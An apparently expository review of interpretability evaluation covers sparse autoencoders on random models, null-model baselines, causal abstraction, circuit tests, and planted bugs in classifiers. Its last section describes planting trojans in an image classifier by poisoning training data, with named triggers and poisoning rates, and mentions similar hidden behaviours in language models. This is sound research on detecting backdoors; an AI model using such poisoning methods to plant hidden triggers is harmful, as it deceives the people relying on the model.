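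In a further control, Heap and colleagues took a trained model and replaced each word's embedding with fresh noise every time the word appeared. Scores fell to about the level of guessing. In the random models, a word kept the same embedding each time it appeared, and this consistency seems to be enough for a high score. One feature from an untrained model was active on the word "papers", and features from randomized models were active on "small" and "tasks". Descriptions of such features are easy to write and usually correct.

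A simple measure did distinguish trained models from random ones. For each feature, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of its activity over different words, which is 0 for a feature that is active only on "papers" and higher for one that is active on many words. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract ideas. In random models, it was usually lower and did not rise in this way. Some features in trained models were active on many different words and still had accurate descriptions, while in random models, descriptions tended to be worse for features that were active on more words.

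A plausible explanation for the high scores on random models is that multiplying by random weights preserves sparse structure already present in the input. Suppose an activation vector x is a combination of a few active features, so that x = Dz, where D contains the features' directions and z contains their strengths. Multiplying x by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions have changed, but the same few features are active at the same strengths, so an SAE can still find them. This calculation covers only one linear step. Experiments on small artificial networks suggest that random layers with ReLUs may also make activations sparser, and Heap and colleagues do not determine which effect matters more.

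The SAEs may have described the random models accurately, since those models do pass on information about individual words. But a high average score doesn't establish that an SAE has found something learned, because the likelihood ratio of a high score for that claim is often close to 1. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may still capture more in trained models than in random ones. The gap between the scores was also wider for the smallest Pythia models, and earlier researchers had found clear differences for one-layer transformers and for models trained on chess games.

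### Recovering features that researchers know are there

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, began with artificial data whose correct features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each data point by adding up an average of about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four recent SAE designs, giving each the correct number of features and the correct average number active per data point.

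They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy of the data and 0 for a copy no more accurate than using the data's average for every point. For feature recovery, they compared each true direction with the closest direction in the SAE by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles.

When all the features were equally common, three of the designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK matched only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9 percent, so the task was possible. TopK allows the same number of active features for every data point, and Korznikov and colleagues think this strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions.

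In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs had an explained variance of about 0.71, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent. Nearly all of the recovered features were among the most common. With the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 9 percent of features account for about 59 percent of all feature activity, so an SAE can explain much of the data without finding the rest.

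Missing the rarest features is understandable, because some appear only about once in 300,000 data points, but the poor result with equally common features is harder to explain. The artificial features were also independent of one another, unlike those in real networks. But on SynthSAEBench, a separate artificial benchmark with correlated features, TopK again recovered features best, and the other designs had low recovery despite explaining 77 to 89 percent of the variance.

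### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues built null models of the SAE itself. An SAE has two parts. Its encoder decides which features are active on an input and how strongly, and its decoder holds a direction for each feature and adds up the active ones to rebuild the activation. The three baselines restrict what one of these parts can learn:

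- The frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training, while the encoder learns normally.
- The frozen encoder keeps its random weights, so only the threshold for each feature's activity and the decoder's directions can adapt.
- The soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions and can change them, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

Korznikov and colleagues trained these baselines and ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google, using 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. Each SAE had 73,728 features. They measured explained variance and ran two tests from earlier work. Sparse probing picks the one feature that best separates two groups of texts, such as positive and negative reviews, and measures how accurately it classifies them, where guessing would score 0.50. Causal editing tries to change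 one fact in the model's output without changing related ones. For example, it replaces some feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" so that the model places Paris in Japan but still says that Parisians speak French. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and at preserving the others.

The table gives averages over three training runs for the BatchTopK design at layer 12, with about 160 active features per token:

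| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

On auto-interpretability, the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88 and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90. The paper's main claim is that the baselines "match fully-trained SAEs", but no single baseline comes close on every measure. The claim uses the best baseline for each one: the soft-frozen decoder for causal editing and interpretability, and the strictly frozen decoder for sparse probing.

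The soft-frozen decoder is also a weak null model, because it can learn a good deal. A cosine of 0.8 allows each direction to turn by 37 degrees from its starting point. That is enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to the starting point, whereas two unrelated directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's activations typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability that an arbitrary true feature lies within 37 degrees of any starting direction is less than 10⁻³¹⁵. A direction is therefore extremely unlikely to match an arbitrary feature closely, but it can still match one partially.

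Their own follow-up experiment shows how much a little turning helps. The last row below is a strictly frozen decoder with the same kind of random start as the soft-frozen ones. (The frozen decoder in the previous table did better because its random directions imitated the spread of real activations.)

| Maximum turn | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (fully trained) | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
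| 37° | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 26° | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 18° | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 0° | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Allowing the decoder directions to turn by 18 degrees raises explained variance from 0.43 to 0.69 and the causal editing score from 0.56 to 0.68. These two measures therefore depend on what the decoder learns, while the sparse probing score hardly changes.

Korznikov and colleagues interpret the success of small turns differently, suspecting that ordinary SAEs also improve mostly through small adjustments to random directions. In one training run, explained variance had reached 0.80 after 5 percent of training, close to its final value of 0.86, while most directions had barely moved. If they are right, the soft-frozen decoder resembles a normal SAE because normal SAEs learn less than people assume. They present this as a hypothesis, and the experiments do not settle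 it.

A simpler explanation for the interpretability and probing results is that both measures depend on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, and the encoder learns normally in both decoder baselines. The frozen encoder is therefore the more relevant null model, and it does worse. Only about 30 percent of its features scored above 0.7 for interpretability. Its probing score of 0.638 is still well above guessing, probably because the test picks the best of 73,728 features, and some will fit a concept by chance.

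The strength of the evidence also varies by layer and model. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the experiments with another layer of Gemma, with Llama-3-8B and with a second SAE design. In 30 comparisons with frozen variants, the fully trained SAE was significantly better on explained variance in all 30, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20. Each condition had only three runs, so the comparisons without a significant difference are weak evidence that the SAEs are equally good. On Llama, the causal editing test could hardly have shown a difference. One variant with a frozen decoder explained none of the variance there, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. An edit that does nothing probably earns about half the available score because it leaves the other facts unchanged.

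High interpretability and probing scores do not show that an SAE's directions are meaningful, but reconstruction, and causal editing in some layers, can distinguish a trained SAE from a strictly random one. The results therefore support a narrower conclusion than the headline. Korznikov and colleagues call their work a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs". They advise developers of new designs to train all three baselines on the same data and report the gap on each measure instead of a single pass or fail.

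### Dead salmon and a menu of null models

The best-known warning about missing baselines comes from brain imaging. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to track the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for those that would look significant by chance.

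*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces the mistake with a randomly initialized BERT, a language model from Google. The paper feeds 300 IMDb film reviews into the network and tests whether components of each layer's activations correlate with whether a review is positive. Some correlations are significant at the usual 5 percent level, because 1,000 tests on pure noise produce about 50 such results. A standard correction for multiple tests should remove them. But a simple probe trained on the same network also predicts sentiment better than guessing, and this is not a statistical accident, because random layers preserve enough information about the words for the probe to use.

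The paper distinguishes four ways an explanation can fail:

- **Estimation error:** The result depends on the particular data, settings or random seed, or the researcher has not corrected for running many tests.
- **Misspecification:** Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the model badly.
- **Non-identifiability:** Several incompatible explanations fit the model equally well.
- **Mismatch with the claim:** The researcher measures one thing and claims another, for example by showing that activations contain information about sentiment and concluding that the network computes sentiment.

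Better statistics can reduce estimation error, and null models can expose many mismatches. To use a null model formally, a researcher applies the whole method to B random networks and counts how many score at least as high as the real one. If the count is k, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 random networks matches the real one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100 random networks, p can be as low as 1/101, or about 0.01.

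This test changed the conclusions of ordinary probing experiments. Probes on every layer of trained BERT predicted the sentiment of reviews better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of the network. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only those on the middle layers did significantly better. The other layers may still contain grammatical information, since much of it is already available from the words themselves and the test measures how much the trained layers add to that.

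A third experiment used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model's representations of their names. The word embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variation. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38 percent by the last layer, while the trained layers improved slightly on the embeddings. The model's later layers therefore seem to have learned something about geography, but comparing the probes only with guessing would have greatly exaggerated how much.

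Different null models isolate different causes of a high score:

| Null model | What it preserves | What a higher score on the real model suggests |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | The architecture and the input | Training matters |
| Trained embeddings, other weights random | The vectors for individual words | Later layers add something to the word vectors |
| One block of layers random | The rest of the trained network | The result depends on that block |
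| Activations rotated at random | Distances and angles between activations | The result depends on particular neurons |
| A partly trained network | What the network learned early on | Later training matters |
| Shuffled labels | The activations and the method's flexibility | The method is not just fitting arbitrary labels |

The null model should match the claim being tested. For example, a linear probe can usually do as well on rotated activations as on the originals, because it can rotate its weights to compensate. Doing no better on the original activations is therefore evidence against the claim that one particular neuron stores a piece of information, but not against the claim that the activations contain it.

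Limited compute is rarely a good reason to leave out these comparisons. Rotating activations or shuffling labels doesn't require retraining the language model, and 20 random draws are enough for a test at the 5 percent level.

### Flexible causal explanations fit random networks

The problems with probes and auto-interpretability scores, which rely on correlations, can also affect experiments that intervene on a network. In causal abstraction, an influential approach of this kind, a researcher proposes an algorithm with named intermediate steps and looks for the part of the network's activations that plays the role of each step.

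For example, the algorithm might determine whether one sentence implies another by first checking for a negation. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies the activations thought to represent negation from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is the interchange-intervention accuracy.

To find the right part of the activations, the researcher needs an alignment map, a function that translates activations into the algorithm's variables and back. Most researchers use linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible function. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without the restriction to linear maps, any network can be mapped perfectly to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions.

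The main assumptions suggest why. One is that different inputs produce different activations, so a flexible enough map can recover the input and compute the proposed algorithm itself. Another is that every possible output has some activation that produces it, so the map can send the algorithm's answer to an activation that makes the network output that answer. The researcher then credits the network with a computation that the map performed.

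Sutter and colleagues also found this in practice. With nonlinear maps, they reached over 80 percent accuracy on random networks for a task about whether pairs of objects are equal, and 100 percent on random Pythia models for a task that requires choosing the right name to complete a sentence. They also found successful maps for trained Pythia models that were too small to do the name task. However, the maps needed for perfect accuracy became simpler as training progressed, which did reflect learning.

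Restricting the maps to linear functions avoids the problem but assumes that networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks do not always do this, and see no principled way to decide how complex a map should be. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had yet found a causal variable stored nonlinearly in a pretrained large language model, although researchers had found nonlinear representations in small recurrent networks. A linear map is therefore a reasonable choice for language models for now, provided researchers state the assumption.

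*Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search*, a blog post, tests the most common linear method, DAS, on BERT. DAS learns a rotation of the activations and looks for the algorithm's variables in the rotated space. On a task about negation and word meaning, it scored 0.87 to 0.95 on the trained network and 0.36 to 0.39 on a random one. The random network may have been an easy baseline to beat, because swapping activations can't have much effect in a network that always gives the same answer. In a related test that randomized BERT from the top layer down, task performance soon fell to the level of such a network.

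Better evidence comes from keeping the trained network and changing the algorithm. When the blog post's author shuffled the predicted outputs or replaced the algorithm's variables with random ones, DAS scored about 0.50, so the rotation was not flexible enough to fit every algorithm. But these alternatives were obviously wrong, and the author acknowledges that a stronger test would use algorithms that are plausible but wrong. The method's inventors also found that DAS's score on a random network rose to 0.64 when the network was very wide, so even a linear map can become too flexible.

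### Beating a null model does not single out an explanation

A null model can rule out that a finding would have appeared anyway, but it can't show that the explanation is the only one that fits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a tiny network whose input, X, is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, both copy X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. The output therefore always equals X, and either node alone is enough to produce it.

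To find the circuit, meaning the part of the network that produces the output, a researcher might set everything outside a candidate circuit to 0 and check whether the output stays correct. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all pass this test perfectly. They also beat a sensible null model, since a network that ignored X would fail. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between {A} and {B}, which are the same size and play identical roles in the network.

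More informative experiments can distinguish between these circuits. If X is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the real output becomes 1. The circuit {B} wrongly predicts 0, because it leaves A out. Setting B to 1 instead rules out {A}, so only {A, B} predicts every result. The right experiments are obvious in this network, but in a large one, the backup pathways may be active only in some contexts, and no one knows in advance which interventions will reveal them. The paper recommends that researchers who cannot separate the remaining explanations report all of them rather than pick one.

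Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three requirements for circuits into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** The circuit and the full model should be equally likely to outperform each other on the task.
- **Independence:** When researchers knock out the circuit, the performance of what remains should be statistically independent of the full model's performance.
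- **Minimality:** Removing any connection from the circuit should significantly change its performance. Because this involves testing many connections, the test needs a correction for multiple comparisons.

Passing all three tests is much harder than showing that a circuit can do the task. In the tiny network, {A} passes equivalence but fails independence, because B still produces the right output when A is removed. {A, B} passes both but fails minimality, because removing either node changes nothing. No circuit passes all three, although {A, B} is the only one that predicts the result of every intervention. When a network has backup pathways, a circuit may therefore fail these tests because of how the network is built rather than because the proposed circuit is wrong.

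The wording of a claim should reflect which alternatives the evidence has excluded. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe can predict refusals from a layer's activations, the layer contains information about refusal, but an earlier layer might cause both the activations and the refusal. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the layer affects refusal on the prompts tested. Even then, the model may have other refusal mechanisms, and the same change may not work on new attempts to get around refusal.

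The remaining ambiguity matters more for some tasks than others. Either {A} or {B} is enough to always predict the tiny network's normal output correctly. But an engineer who wants to stop the network from responding to X needs to know about both nodes, because disabling only one has no effect.

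## Finding bugs planted in image classifiers

Comparing a tool with a null model shows whether it reports things that aren't there. To test whether a tool also reveals real flaws, researchers train a flaw into a model, for instance by teaching it to diagnose a disease from a hospital's label on the X-ray, and then see whether people can find the flaw with the tool. Since the researchers know the right answer, they can count hits, misses and false alarms. The image studies described here date from 2020 to 2023, and researchers have since planted hidden behaviors in language models in much the same way.

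### Checking that the model has the bug

Putting a flaw in the training data doesn't guarantee that the model will learn it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted every bird in a set of photographs onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, so that a classifier would learn to recognize the background instead of the animal. To check that it had, they showed it backgrounds with no animals, and it labeled 97 percent of them as the expected animal.

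This result shows that the background is enough for the classifier, but the classifier may also use the animal. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) trained a model on the same dataset and found that it was also highly accurate when shown only the animals. A saliency map that highlights the dog could therefore be correct, even though it would count as a mistake in the 2020 study.

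Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by ensuring that the original picture doesn't help predict the label. They take photographs of two bird species and assign each one a new label by coin toss. They then add an artifact, such as a watermark, to every photograph with a positive label. A model that ignores the watermark will be right half the time on average. On 200 test images, its chance of reaching 95 percent accuracy is less than 10⁻⁴³, so a model that does reach 95 percent must be using the watermark. More generally, if each label is kept with probability r and flipped otherwise, a model that ignores the artifact has an expected accuracy of at most the larger of r and 1 − r.

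This certainty requires an unusual model, since most real classifiers that rely on a misleading cue have also learned something legitimate. Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, planted a more natural bug in a text classifier by deleting every negative review that contained the word "movie". The retrained classifier's accuracy on test reviews containing the word was 47.5 percent, about the same as guessing, so it had evidently learned to treat "movie" as a sign of a positive review. No single review looked unusual, and fewer than 3.3 percent contained the word.

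### Four bugs and fifteen methods

The 2020 study sorted bugs by whether they enter through the training data, the model's weights or the input at test time. It tested feature attribution methods on four of them:

| Source | Bug | What the maps showed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Each animal always has the same kind of background | Most methods highlighted the background |
| Training data | 10 percent of labels are wrong | Maps for a mislabeled image hardly changed |
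| Weights | Random numbers replace trained weights, from the top layer down | Guided Backpropagation and similar methods did not respond to the upper layers |
| Input | The images are of a kind the model never learned | Maps often looked like those from a suitable model |

For the background bug, Adebayo and colleagues used SSIM to compare the maps from 15 methods with two reference maps. The first reference gave the whole background a high score and the animal none. Thirteen methods had similarities between 0.44 and 0.70, but two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08. The second reference was the method's own map of the empty background, with the animal's area blanked out, and every method scored between 0.78 and 0.98. The second comparison is much easier to pass because it compares a method with itself. Even a method whose maps didn't depend on the classifier could score well, since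 both images have the same background. One of the two SmoothGrad variants that scored below 0.08 on the first reference had the highest score on the second.

For the label bug, they compared two maps of the same training image, one from a network trained with the correct label and one from a network trained with the wrong label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so the maps would probably not help anyone find mislabeled images. But the network trained with wrong labels may not have learned most of them. Its training accuracy was about 93 percent, and it could have reached 90 percent while ignoring all the flipped labels, so it must have learned at least about a third of them, but perhaps not many more. If it still classified a mislabeled dog as a dog, we would expect even a correct map to change little.

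Influence functions, a different kind of tool, did better on this bug. They estimate how much each training example affects the model's error on a given image. Adebayo and colleagues ranked each training image by its influence on the model's error on that same image. In a small trial with 50 mislabeled images, they had to check an average of 11 percent of the training set to find them. Checking in random order would take about 50 percent on average for any one image.

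The test with unfamiliar images shows that visual comparisons can mislead. When a network trained on handwritten digits was given pictures of clothing, its gradient maps had an SSIM of 0.70 with those from a network trained on clothing, although the rank correlation between their pixels was about zero.

### What 54 testers relied on

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sold a classifier of dog breeds. They recruited the testers through a university mailing list, and more than 80 percent reported experience with machine learning. The testers saw photographs, the model's predictions, and saliency maps from one of three methods. They rated whether the model was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings included:

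| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bug | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Learned the backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on random labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The label bug was more extreme here than in the earlier experiment because all the labels were random. Testers also rejected a model whose last layer had random weights and a model that they saw classifying breeds it had never learned. For all three bugs, they relied mainly on the predictions, which were plainly wrong, and rarely on the maps. Idahl and colleagues point out that accuracy figures are enough to detect a bug like random weights. They think explanations are needed for models that are right for the wrong reasons.

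The background bug was the only one of that kind in the study, and the maps seem to have had some effect on how testers judged it. Most testers said the maps did not highlight what they expected. With gradient maps, the mean rating was 2.35 for the defective model and 3.88 for the sound one. With SmoothGrad, the means were 1.98 and 3.77. With Integrated Gradients, however, the defective model rated slightly higher, at 3.05 against 2.81. The study had no group that saw only predictions, so it can't show how much the maps contributed. Dogs on pasted backgrounds may have looked suspicious without any map.

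The experimenters also chose photographs that contained the planted backgrounds, which gave the testers an advantage that engineers usually lack. Idahl and colleagues warn that this practice overstates how useful explanations are. In their experiment with movie reviews, someone who read explanations for 20 randomly chosen reviews would have only about an even chance of seeing one that contained the bug.

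### Known signals, unknown signals and false alarms

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether people could find a bug they were not looking for. They trained classifiers on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. The hand classifier sorted children into five stages of bone development. For its defective versions, they added one of three spurious signals to every training image of a child before puberty: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. A spurious signal is a feature that predicts the label but has no real connection to it.

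To verify the bug, the researchers calculated a spurious score, which measures how often adding the signal made a model switch to the affected class. They tested this on images that had no signal and that the model had not assigned to that class. They called a model spurious if it switched more than 85 percent of the time, and normal if it switched less than 10 percent of the time for every signal and class.

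They then used SSIM to compare saliency maps in three ways:

- The known-signal measure compares the spurious model's map of an image containing the signal with an ideal map that marks only the signal. Higher is better.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares the spurious and normal models' maps of an image without the signal. This represents a user who doesn't know what to look for. Lower is better, because a user can't notice a problem if the two models' maps look alike.
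- The false-alarm measure compares the two models' maps of an image containing the signal. Lower is better. A second version compares the normal model's map with the ideal map for the spurious one.

The results for the hospital tag on hand X-rays were:

| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
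| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

All four methods marked the tag when the model relied on it, but they also marked it when the model did not. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods cannot reliably reveal an unknown signal. The cause-for-concern figure of 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation supports this. The evidence is less clear for the other three methods, because a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 is weak by the study's rule of thumb. The maps from the two models did differ, but the table doesn't show how much the maps from two normal models would differ. In any case, an engineer usually has no sound copy of the model to compare it with.

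The blurred background was harder to detect, even for someone who knew about it. On hand X-rays, the known-signal measure ranged from 0.13 to 0.21. These figures may be unreliable, because another table in the appendix appears to report the same comparison under a different name, with values from 0.49 to 0.92. For the tag, Guided Backpropagation ranks first in both tables.

### The return of Guided Backpropagation

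Guided Backpropagation failed the 2018 randomization test, yet it was the best of the four methods at marking a known tag. It was also the best on the knee and dog images, but it had the highest false-alarm figures on all three datasets.

The method scores high for the tag partly because of the fault that the 2018 test exposed. It tends to highlight whatever stands out in the image, such as a tag on an X-ray, so its map has a similarity of 0.61 with the ideal map even when the model ignores the tag. Someone who sees the tag highlighted therefore learns little about the model, because the method would probably have highlighted the tag whether or not the model used it.

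But Guided Backpropagation's score rises from 0.61 to 0.81 when the model relies on the tag. This 0.20 increase is about the same as Integrated Gradients' (0.21) and larger than SmoothGrad's (0.13) or the gradient's (0.09). On knees and dogs, Guided Backpropagation's increase is the largest of the four (0.13 and 0.07). On dogs, the gradient's map matched the ideal map slightly better when the model did not rely on the tag. Differences in SSIM are a crude measure, but they are no evidence that the three other methods, which had done better in 2018, distinguish the two models better.

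The earlier rejection of Guided Backpropagation was therefore partly justified but too broad. As the randomization test suggested, a single map from the method is poor evidence that a model relies on the highlighted features. But the test did not show that the method is worse than its rivals at finding bugs, and on this task it may not be. Some of the false alarms may be correct, because the spurious score counts only changed predictions, and a tag could raise a normal model's score for a class without changing its prediction.

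The 2020 study used the randomization test to help choose the three methods it gave testers, and left out Guided Backpropagation. The 2022 study gave its participants only SmoothGrad from this family. So neither study shows whether people would have done better or worse with Guided Backpropagation.

### What informed and uninformed users decided

The 2022 study also tested TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which measures how much a class depends on a concept the user chooses. To test for hospital tags, the user collects images with and without tags and trains a linear probe to tell them apart using the activations in one layer of the model. The probe's weights give a direction in that layer that represents "tag". TCAV then uses the gradient to check whether moving the activations in that direction would raise the score for a class such as "before puberty".

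TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but it had trouble detecting the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, they found no significant difference between the normal and spurious models. TCAV can therefore detect a model's reliance on a tag only if someone thinks to test for it.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, again on a scale from 1 to 5. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some participants knew about the possible spurious signals (informed) and others did not (blinded). They saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, the most influential training images or, in the control group, only the predictions. These are the median ratings:

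| Explanation | Normal model, blinded | Spurious model, blinded | Normal model, informed | Spurious model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None (control) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the informed participants given TCAV rejected the spurious model, with a median rating of 2. Blinded participants did not reject it with any explanation, but the explanations did make them more cautious. All three blinded groups with explanations gave it a 3, compared with 4 in the control group, and the study marks these results as statistically significant.

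A useful explanation should lower the rating of the spurious model without lowering that of the good one. By this standard, influential training images did not help, since every median rating was 3. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the median ratings of the two models differed by one point, whether or not the participants were informed. Informed TCAV users may have rejected the spurious model partly because they rated both models more harshly, but medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this.

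Zhou and colleagues note that users can test for a signal they already suspect by running the model on pairs of images with and without the artifact and comparing the predictions. This test is simpler, and the spurious score does almost exactly the same thing, without looking inside the model. TCAV was therefore most successful where a strong black-box baseline was available, but the study did not offer that baseline to the control group.

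### Information that people may not see

A tool's output might contain evidence of a bug even if people fail to notice it. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues tested this in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) by replacing the human user with a trained classifier. For each artifact, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. The classifier learned from explanations of 70 models of each kind, then had to predict which of the other 60 models relied on the artifact, using only their explanations. The tool's score is the classifier's accuracy, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

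The task was to classify simple computer-generated shapes, and the artifacts were a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image. With maps from Integrated Gradients, accuracy was between 0.72 and 0.83 on one dataset and at least 0.98 on the other. On the second dataset, it remained at least 0.98 for images that neither contained the artifact nor belonged to the affected class. Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign of the bug in these maps, but did not test whether other people could.

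This result rebuts the 2022 study less than it first appears to. The classifier was trained on explanations from 140 models labeled as having or not having the same artifact, so it was not detecting an unknown one. An engineer with one suspicious model has no such collection. The two groups of models had also trained on different data, and the classifier may have detected some other effect of that difference. A second classifier given only the models' output scores would be a useful control.

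Their criticism of the 2022 measures is more damaging. They built an artificial method that always draws the ideal map and another that draws pure noise. The ideal map scored 1.000 on the known-signal measure, but the noise scored 0.965. The other two measures also barely distinguished them. With the trained classifier, the ideal map scored 0.82 and the noise scored 0.51.

The high score for noise is surprising, because two images of random noise normally have an SSIM near zero. The likely reason is that the values in both maps are small compared with the constants in the SSIM formula, which brings the result close to 1 whatever the maps show. For example, two unrelated patches with equal averages and variances of 0.00001 have an SSIM of about 0.98 if the relevant constant is 0.0009. Noise will not always score so high, but a known-signal score of 0.81 is hard to interpret without the score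 for noise on the same scale.

### How much of the map falls on the artifact

Zhou and colleagues used a measure that is easier to interpret. They summed the absolute scores inside the area where the artifact could appear and divided by the sum for the whole map. Since their models had to use the artifact, nearly all of the total should fall in that area. The area includes places where the artifact could appear but doesn't, because a model can also learn that an image without a watermark is negative.

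The researchers trained 100 models on images of pairs of similar bird species with five kinds of artifact: blurring, dimming, a color shift, noise and a watermark. They then tested five saliency methods on the models that exceeded 95 percent accuracy, which were about 70 percent of the total. No method consistently put nearly all of its score in the right area. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69 percent of its score in areas that covered 40 percent of the image. A random map would have put 40 percent there.

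The methods generally revealed the presence of a watermark better than its absence, so they could mislead users about why a model gave a negative answer. SHAP also gave a larger share of the attribution to watermarks in larger type. A debugging tool should do the opposite, because people can already see a large watermark and need the most help with faint ones.

The measure penalizes faint scores spread over many pixels outside the artifact. Suppose a watermark covers 5 percent of an image and each of its pixels scores ten times as much as a pixel elsewhere. The watermark would stand out clearly to a viewer, but it would get only 34 percent of the total score. A low share therefore doesn't always mean a person would miss the artifact, and Zhou and colleagues did not run a user study to check.

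Zhou and colleagues applied the same idea to beer reviews. After assigning labels at random, they changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The resulting classifier was more than 97 percent accurate, so it must have relied on these words. These words made up 7.9 percent of the text but got only 8.6 percent of the classifier's attention weights, which some researchers treat as an explanation. Zhou and colleagues recommend that anyone investigating a real model first train a similar model that must use a known feature, and check that the chosen tool highlights it.

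### Finding a trigger without an example of it

Saliency maps can reveal a bug only in an image that contains it. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, therefore compared them with tools that need no such image. They planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 classifier. A trojan is a hidden rule that links a trigger to a wrong answer. There were three types:

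- Patch trojans respond to a small picture pasted into the image. A smiley face turned any image into a "bullfrog".
- Style trojans respond to a texture applied to the whole image, such as jaguar spots.
- Natural-feature trojans respond to an object that was already in the photograph. A fork made the classifier answer "cicada".

Casper and colleagues planted each patch or style trojan by altering about one training image in 3,000. For natural-feature trojans, they changed only the label, on about one training image in 1,500. The patches worked on 92 to 98 percent of test images and the styles on 82 to 100 percent, but the natural features worked on only 31 to 43 percent. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

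The first test measured how well maps from 16 attribution methods matched the location of a patch in an image. Most of the methods barely beat an edge detector, if at all. The same comparison had raised doubts about saliency maps in 2018, but without a known right answer to score the maps against.

Next they tested nine feature synthesis methods, which build an image or patch that makes the classifier give a chosen answer. If a trojan makes the classifier answer "cicada" when an image contains a fork, a good method should produce something that looks like a fork when the chosen answer is "cicada". They surveyed 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the results of a different method, and the tenth saw the results of all nine. For each trojan, participants picked the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time.

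No single method helped people find the trigger more than half the time on average. The best methods included two that used an image generator to make realistic patches and one that searched for natural images with a similar effect on the classifier. Showing people the output of all nine methods together worked best overall, though not by a statistically significant margin. None of the methods succeeded on style trojans. The image-and-text model CLIP, used as an automatic judge, did worse than the human participants, so it was not a good substitute for them.

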